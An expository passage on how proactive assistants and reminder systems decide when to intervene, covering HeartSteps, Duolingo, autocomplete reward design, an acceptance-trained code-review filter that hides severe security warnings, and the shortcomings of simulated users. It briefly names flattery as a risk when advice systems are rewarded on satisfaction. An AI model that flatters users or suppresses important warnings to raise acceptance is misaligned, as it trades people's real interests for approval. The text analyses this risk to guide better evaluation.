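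### Counting the future cost of an interruption

The filters described so far treat each suggestion separately. But an interruption can make people less responsive to the next one, and some learning systems try to account for this effect.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for a phone app that encourages people with raised blood pressure to be more active. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion, such as going for a walk. Its reward is based on the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes, so it learns from what people do rather than from whether they say they liked the suggestion.

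In an earlier trial with 37 adults, suggestions had less effect on people who had recently received many. The new algorithm therefore keeps a running measure of recent suggestions, called the dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision

A suggestion counts for half as much after about 13 decisions, or nearly three days. If the app sent one every time, the dosage would approach 20. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much future activity it would lose by sending another suggestion now, and favours sending only if

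gain in activity now > discount × (future activity if it stays silent − future activity if it sends)

The discount makes later activity count for less. Suppose a suggestion would add 0.3 units of activity now and the discount is 0.9. If sending it lowers expected future activity from 5.0 to 4.8, the discounted loss is 0.18, which is less than the gain, so the app should send it. If the person has had many suggestions lately and sending it lowers expected future activity from 4.0 to 3.5, the discounted loss is 0.45, so the app should not send it.

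The algorithm can only estimate these values, so it sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the estimated chance that the gain outweighs the downside. The researchers kept that probability between 10% and 80%, so the app always has a chance to detect a change in a person's response.

In simulations based on the earlier trial, the algorithm earned more reward for 29 of 37 participants than a standard one that considered only the next 30 minutes. The two algorithms also differed in how they modelled people's ordinary activity, so the dosage may not explain all of the improvement.

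The first eight people to use the new version took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision than they had in the week before they installed the app. There was no comparison group, and there were two problems with the algorithm. One person showed no sign of responding, yet their chance of being sent a suggestion stayed between 20% and 40%. Another responded well at first but less from about 10 July, and the algorithm didn't start reducing the suggestions until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that they needed to improve their estimate of the suggestions' later negative effects.

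Duolingo, the language-learning app, varies its practice reminders to avoid repetition. It chooses among pre-written reminders using a bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and gradually favours the ones that work best, measured here by completed lessons. An ordinary bandit would keep sending the best reminder, but an analysis of about 200 million reminders confirmed that new ones are more persuasive. Duolingo therefore lowers a reminder's score after a learner has seen it, then lets the score recover over time.

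Suppose one reminder persuades 12% of learners when it is new and another persuades 10%. If seeing the first one yesterday reduces its rate to 8%, the second is the better choice today. *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2021) studies the general problem, in which an option's expected reward falls as soon as the system uses it and recovers while it is idle.

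Duolingo reports that with the new algorithm, more learners completed lessons, and they did so more often. But many learners would have completed a lesson whatever reminder they received. To avoid over-crediting reminders sent to the keenest learners, Duolingo compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. The data published by Duolingo Research record whether the learner "converted within 2 hours", but not whether the reminder was the reason.

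The algorithm chooses which reminder to send, so it can make reminders feel fresher without making them less frequent. That is reasonable for language practice. A hospital could also vary the appearance of a warning about a fatal drug interaction, but it shouldn't hold the warning back because the doctor saw one yesterday.

*Is now a good time?*, by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, describes how Twitter used reinforcement learning to decide whether and when to send notifications, because too many could lead users to disable them. In an experiment on the live service, more users stayed, but that doesn't show that the notifications helped them.

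### When the reward is typing speed

A designer could avoid rewarding acceptance by rewarding the time a suggestion saves. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, tried this with software that offers to finish a word. They measured the reward in units of the time it takes to write one character:

- **Accepted suggestion:** (1 − α) × length − β
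- **Ignored suggestion:** −α × length − β
- **No suggestion:** 0

Here α is the penalty for reading one character, and β is the penalty for looking at the suggestion. The researchers initially set α to about 0.08 and β to about 0.12. A five-character suggestion then scores about 4.5 if the user accepts it and about −0.5 if not, so it is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above about 10%.

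Reinforcement learning could in principle improve on a fixed threshold by planning ahead. After someone types "th", which could begin "this" or "they", a system that considers only the current step might guess, while one that plans ahead could wait for the next letter. But in tests with a simulated user who always accepted correct suggestions, the best learning method did not score significantly higher than a fixed threshold (9.37 versus 9.27).

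The researchers then measured how much suggestions slowed nine people typing sentences they were given. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and an incorrect one by about 50, and longer suggestions caused no more delay. Because the delays were so short, the best policy for speed was to show the top suggestion every time, however unlikely it was to be right.

Earlier research cited by Chitnis and colleagues found that people don't want suggestions all the time, but often prefer having them even when they slow typing. Typing speed therefore leaves out much of what people care about, and Chitnis and colleagues recommend that future work focus on satisfaction and convenience. Both are closer to approval than typing speed is, so using them brings back the risk of flattery for any system that gives advice.

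The nine people were no less likely to accept a suggestion after they had already seen many. This is weak evidence against fatigue, because the group was small and the experiment didn't follow them through months of everyday use. Long-term evidence is scarce. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on AI systems that adapt to people, and only 11 of them observed more than a single episode.

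### Testing a learned policy for both acceptance and correctness

A filter can improve most of the usual measures and still hide the most important interventions. Suppose an AI code reviewer makes 1,000 comments. Half are correct, and 50 of the correct ones concern severe security flaws. Developers often put off the security fixes because they take a long time. The company trains a filter on which comments developers accepted, and the filter hides 400 comments. Developers respond to the remaining comments as they did before.

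| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on severe flaws | 50, of which 20 accepted | 20, of which 8 accepted |
| Other correct comments | 450, of which 270 accepted | 420, of which 252 accepted |
| Incorrect comments | 500, of which 100 accepted | 160, of which 32 accepted |
| Acceptance rate | 39% | 49% |
| Precision | 50% | 73% |
| Conditional acceptance, correct | 58% | 59% |
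| Conditional acceptance, incorrect | 20% | 20% |

Acceptance and precision both rise, and conditional acceptance hardly changes. But developers now fix 8 severe flaws instead of 20. The company has to examine the hidden comments and count the severe cases separately to discover this.

A system that filters comments can start by randomly withholding a small share of those the filter would otherwise show, and showing a small share of those it would otherwise hide. The HeartSteps algorithm does both, because its probability of sending a suggestion never reaches 0% or 100%.

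Withholding some comments shows what people do without help. If developers fix 70% of the flaws that the reviewer reports and 30% of those it finds but doesn't mention, the comments raise the fix rate by 40 percentage points. The acceptance rate would be 70%, which includes flaws that developers would have fixed anyway. Penda made a similar comparison when it ran its checks but hid the results from half of its clinicians.

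The company can check whether the filter is still right by showing developers a random sample of the hidden comments. If it shows 50 of 1,000 hidden comments and developers accept 4, they would probably have accepted about 80 of the 1,000. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 190.

Randomising interventions means that some people receive ones they don't want. A HeartSteps user who never responded could still expect about 45 suggestions over the 90-day trial at the minimum probability of 10%. Withholding a serious warning at random could do much more harm, so a company should randomise only low-risk interventions and test high-risk ones on cases with known answers.

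Reviewers then need to judge a random sample of both shown and hidden interventions, without knowing which ones the filter hid or how people responded. Researchers can use these judgements to calculate conditional acceptance and estimate how many correct interventions the filter removed.

The company should also check whether accepted changes last. For example, it could look at the code again after a month and count only the changes that developers kept. This excludes suggestions that people accept and then undo, but it still counts mistakes that nobody notices, so the reviewers also need to examine some of the kept changes.

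For severe cases, the company can set a minimum recall before the test and reject any policy that falls below it, however much acceptance improves. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%, the company needs 59 severe cases if the policy catches all of them, or 93 if it misses one. A minimum of 99% requires 299 cases with no misses. Ordinary use may not produce that many for years, so the company would have to collect past incidents or plant known faults.

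The test also has to last long enough for people's behaviour to change. A new filter might make people more attentive at first, or lead them over several months to assume that nothing is wrong when the AI doesn't intervene. Keeping a small group on the old policy would let the company separate these effects from other changes.

### What simulated users can't show

Developers of proactive assistants often test them on simulated users first, because experiments on people are slow and can annoy the participants. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* uses one AI model to play a phone user and another to play an assistant that offers to do tasks. It varies the model playing the user and measures how often each one accepts proposals from the same assistants.

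| Simulated user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as assistant | GPT-5 as assistant | Gemini 3 Flash as assistant | Qwen 3 4B as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% | 70.7% | 68.0% | 61.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.5% | 34.7% | 32.9% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.0% | 77.0% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The acceptance rate for Claude's proposals fell from about 80% to about 50% when Claude also played the user. Claude had the highest acceptance rate with every user, but the order of the other assistants changed, although the paper says it stayed the same. Qwen, the smallest assistant, moved from last place to third when Qwen also played the user. The assistant that completed the most tasks also changed, from Claude to Gemini.

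Acceptance was also a poor guide to success. When Qwen played both the user and the assistant, the user accepted 76.4% of the proposals, but the assistant succeeded in only 11.5% of its attempts at the test scenarios. Training an assistant on this user's acceptance would reward many proposals that did not lead to success.

A low acceptance rate can partly reflect the simulation's turn limit. In the main test, the user rejected about 8% of GPT-5's proposals and was still undecided on about another 22% when the simulation reached its limit of ten turns. A longer simulation might have produced a higher acceptance rate from the same assistant and user.

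The paper suggests using acceptance and success as rewards for training future assistants. An assistant trained with a lenient simulated user would probably learn to interrupt more often than one trained with a strict user, and neither may suit real people. The paper also acknowledges that its simulated users don't get tired, multitask or differ in how much they trust the assistant. This makes them unsuited to measuring alert fatigue or habituation.

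Basing a simulation on a particular person may make it more realistic. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulated people using their recorded sessions with coding agents, then asked 16 of them to judge the simulated replies. They marked about half as "Sounds like me" and most of the others as partly like them. A reply can sound like a person even if that person would have made a different decision, so these ratings don't measure how well the simulation predicts acceptance.

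In a much larger study, *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared simulated behaviour with what developers actually did. They recorded 1,246 professional developers for three days, collecting about 4.6 million actions. For each real sequence, they had an AI model generate a simulated one of the same length for a developer with the same background.

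The simulated developers mostly edited code and moved between files in a straightforward order. The real ones spent more time selecting and reading code, opened files they turned out not to need, and undid some of their changes. They also worked in quick bursts separated by pauses of tens of seconds, while the simulated actions came about a second apart. An assistant trained only on the simulated sessions would have little chance to learn what a long pause means, even though pauses are one of the main signs it could use to decide when to intervene.

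The researchers then trained three small models to predict what a developer was trying to do, and tested them on real sessions.

| Training data | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Simulated sessions | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Real sessions | 5.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Simulated sessions, then real ones | 7.6% | 6.5% | 5.2% |

Training on simulated sessions alone reduced accuracy for all three models, though only by about four or five correct predictions out of 759. Training on real sessions raised accuracy by more than that, and training on simulated sessions first increased the gain. Li and colleagues measured whether the models could tell what developers wanted to do, but a developer may want to fix a bug and still reject an offer of help with it.
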